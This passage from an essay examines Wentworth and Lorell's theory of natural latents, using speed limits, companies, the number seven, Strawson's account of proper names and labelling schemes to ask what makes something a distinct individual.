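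A simple example shows why the omission matters. Suppose a road's speed limit could be any of eight values, and the police follow an unwritten custom that lets drivers exceed it by one of four amounts. If every officer knows both, two officers share five bits. The speed limit is redundant over the officers, but it doesn't mediate between them, because it accounts for only three of those bits. The limit and the custom together would mediate, but the custom isn't part of the law.

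Redundancy alone also doesn't separate one law from another. Officers who know the speed limit know that theft is illegal, what language they speak and what day of the week it is, and all of this is redundant over them. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument makes it plausible that an outsider would learn what the laws are, but it doesn't explain why the speed limit and the ban on theft are separate laws.

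A company falls somewhere between a physical object like the Moon and a non-spatial one like a novel. Its staff are in some sense its parts, and most of them know its name, what it sells and who runs it. Banks, customers and the tax office have the same information without being parts of the company. A shell company may have no staff or premises, and then nearly everything anyone can learn about it comes from records.

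Unlike the parts of a physical object, records and observers can also all be wrong in the same way. If every officer misremembers a speed limit, the belief they share is not the law. If all the surviving copies of a poem repeat one scribe's mistake, their common text is not what the poet wrote. The rock under the crater Tycho moves with the rest of the Moon because it is joined to it, whereas a record matches a law only if somebody took care to make it match.

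Records also don't distinguish real individuals from arbitrary ones. If a book discusses the Eiffel Tower and the Old North Church as a pair, every accurate copy carries the same information about that pair. An unphotographed boulder on the far side of the Moon appears in no records, yet it is as good an example of a single body as any. Redundancy over records measures how well known something is, which helps explain why two people can talk about the same novel or law, but it doesn't explain what holds an individual together.

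### The number seven

The number seven has no parts in space, but it has something like instances, such as the days of the week and the colours in Newton's rainbow. Counting either collection gives the same number, so seven resembles a category of collections.

A latent has to be uncertain to carry any information. The number of eggs in a basket can be a latent. If it is equally likely to be anything from one to eight, it has three bits of entropy, and a photograph of the basket shares those bits with the basket. But seven is only one value of this latent. The number seven itself never varies, so it has zero entropy and can't carry information as a latent.

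A constant passes the redundancy test trivially, because an observer knows its value without examining any of the parts. It mediates between parts only if they were already independent. The numbers seven and eight are therefore both natural latents over any two independent things, such as a teapot and a distant star. The theory doesn't distinguish between them, because it treats latents that carry the same information as equivalent.

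Like a number, the chair's geometry doesn't vary, but an observer can be unsure what it is. Uncertainty about numbers is harder to model, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one. The ideal Bayesian observers in Wentworth and Lorell's theorems therefore can't be unsure whether a large number is prime, though real people can. A different theory, built for limited reasoners, might allow for this uncertainty.

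### Giving each individual a label

A commenter in a discussion of Wentworth's work suggested another way to handle unique things, which doesn't require shared information among their parts. The number of conceivable objects of size $v$ grows roughly as $e^v$, but a universe of volume $V$ has room for only about $V/v$ of them. (The commenter wrote this fraction upside down.) When there are far more possible descriptions than actual objects, an observer can give each object its own label, of length about $\log(V/v)$.

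A thousand yes-or-no facts about a person allow $2^{1000}$ possible descriptions, a number with 302 digits. But only about eight billion people are alive, so 33 bits are enough to give each of them a different label. The commenter notes that we sort people and companies into types, but once the type is clear, we mostly refer to them by such labels.

The commenter also saw that the argument was incomplete, since observers can usually do much better than using one label per object. The commenter proposed combining labels with other theories of abstraction. Statisticians sometimes approximate a large table with a few patterns that recur in many rows, plus a short list of exceptions. An observer could similarly store what dogs have in common once, then record under "Rex" only that he has three legs and lives next door.

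A label takes few bits, but that doesn't determine which things should have one. Labelling each grain on a beach with a trillion grains of sand would take 40 bits per grain, or about five terabytes in total, and nobody would ever use most of the labels. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, whom Koslicki quotes, had a better criterion. A group of speakers needs a proper name for a thing when they often have to refer to it, care whether it is the same thing on different occasions, and have no short description that all of them could use. A description like "the yellow one in the middle" works only until somebody rearranges the row.

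Strawson's account also conflicts with the idea that speakers must share information about an individual. He thought that a name is useful partly because there is no single fact about its bearer that everybody has to know. One person may know Bismarck as the man who unified Germany and another as a neighbour with large dogs. They can still use his name to talk about the same man, although neither could work out what the other knows. Strong redundancy over observers would require them to share some substantial fact about him.

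But a label doesn't help anyone recognise the object it names. Koslicki mentions that people used the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for what they took to be stars, and later discovered that both were names for the planet Venus. Nobody could have found the mistake by examining the names. Astronomers had to follow the bright object in the evening sky and the one in the morning sky and work out that they were on a single path. The name "the Moon" is also short, and it can't be used to predict where the Moon will be next month.

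Labels can also give scattered things the shared information they lack. A dry cleaner who takes in fifty identical suits pins a numbered ticket to each jacket and a ticket with the same number to its trousers. Anyone can then tell from either piece which suit it belongs to, even if the jacket and trousers hang in different rooms. The number is redundant across the two pieces because the cleaner had already decided that they were one suit and put it on both.
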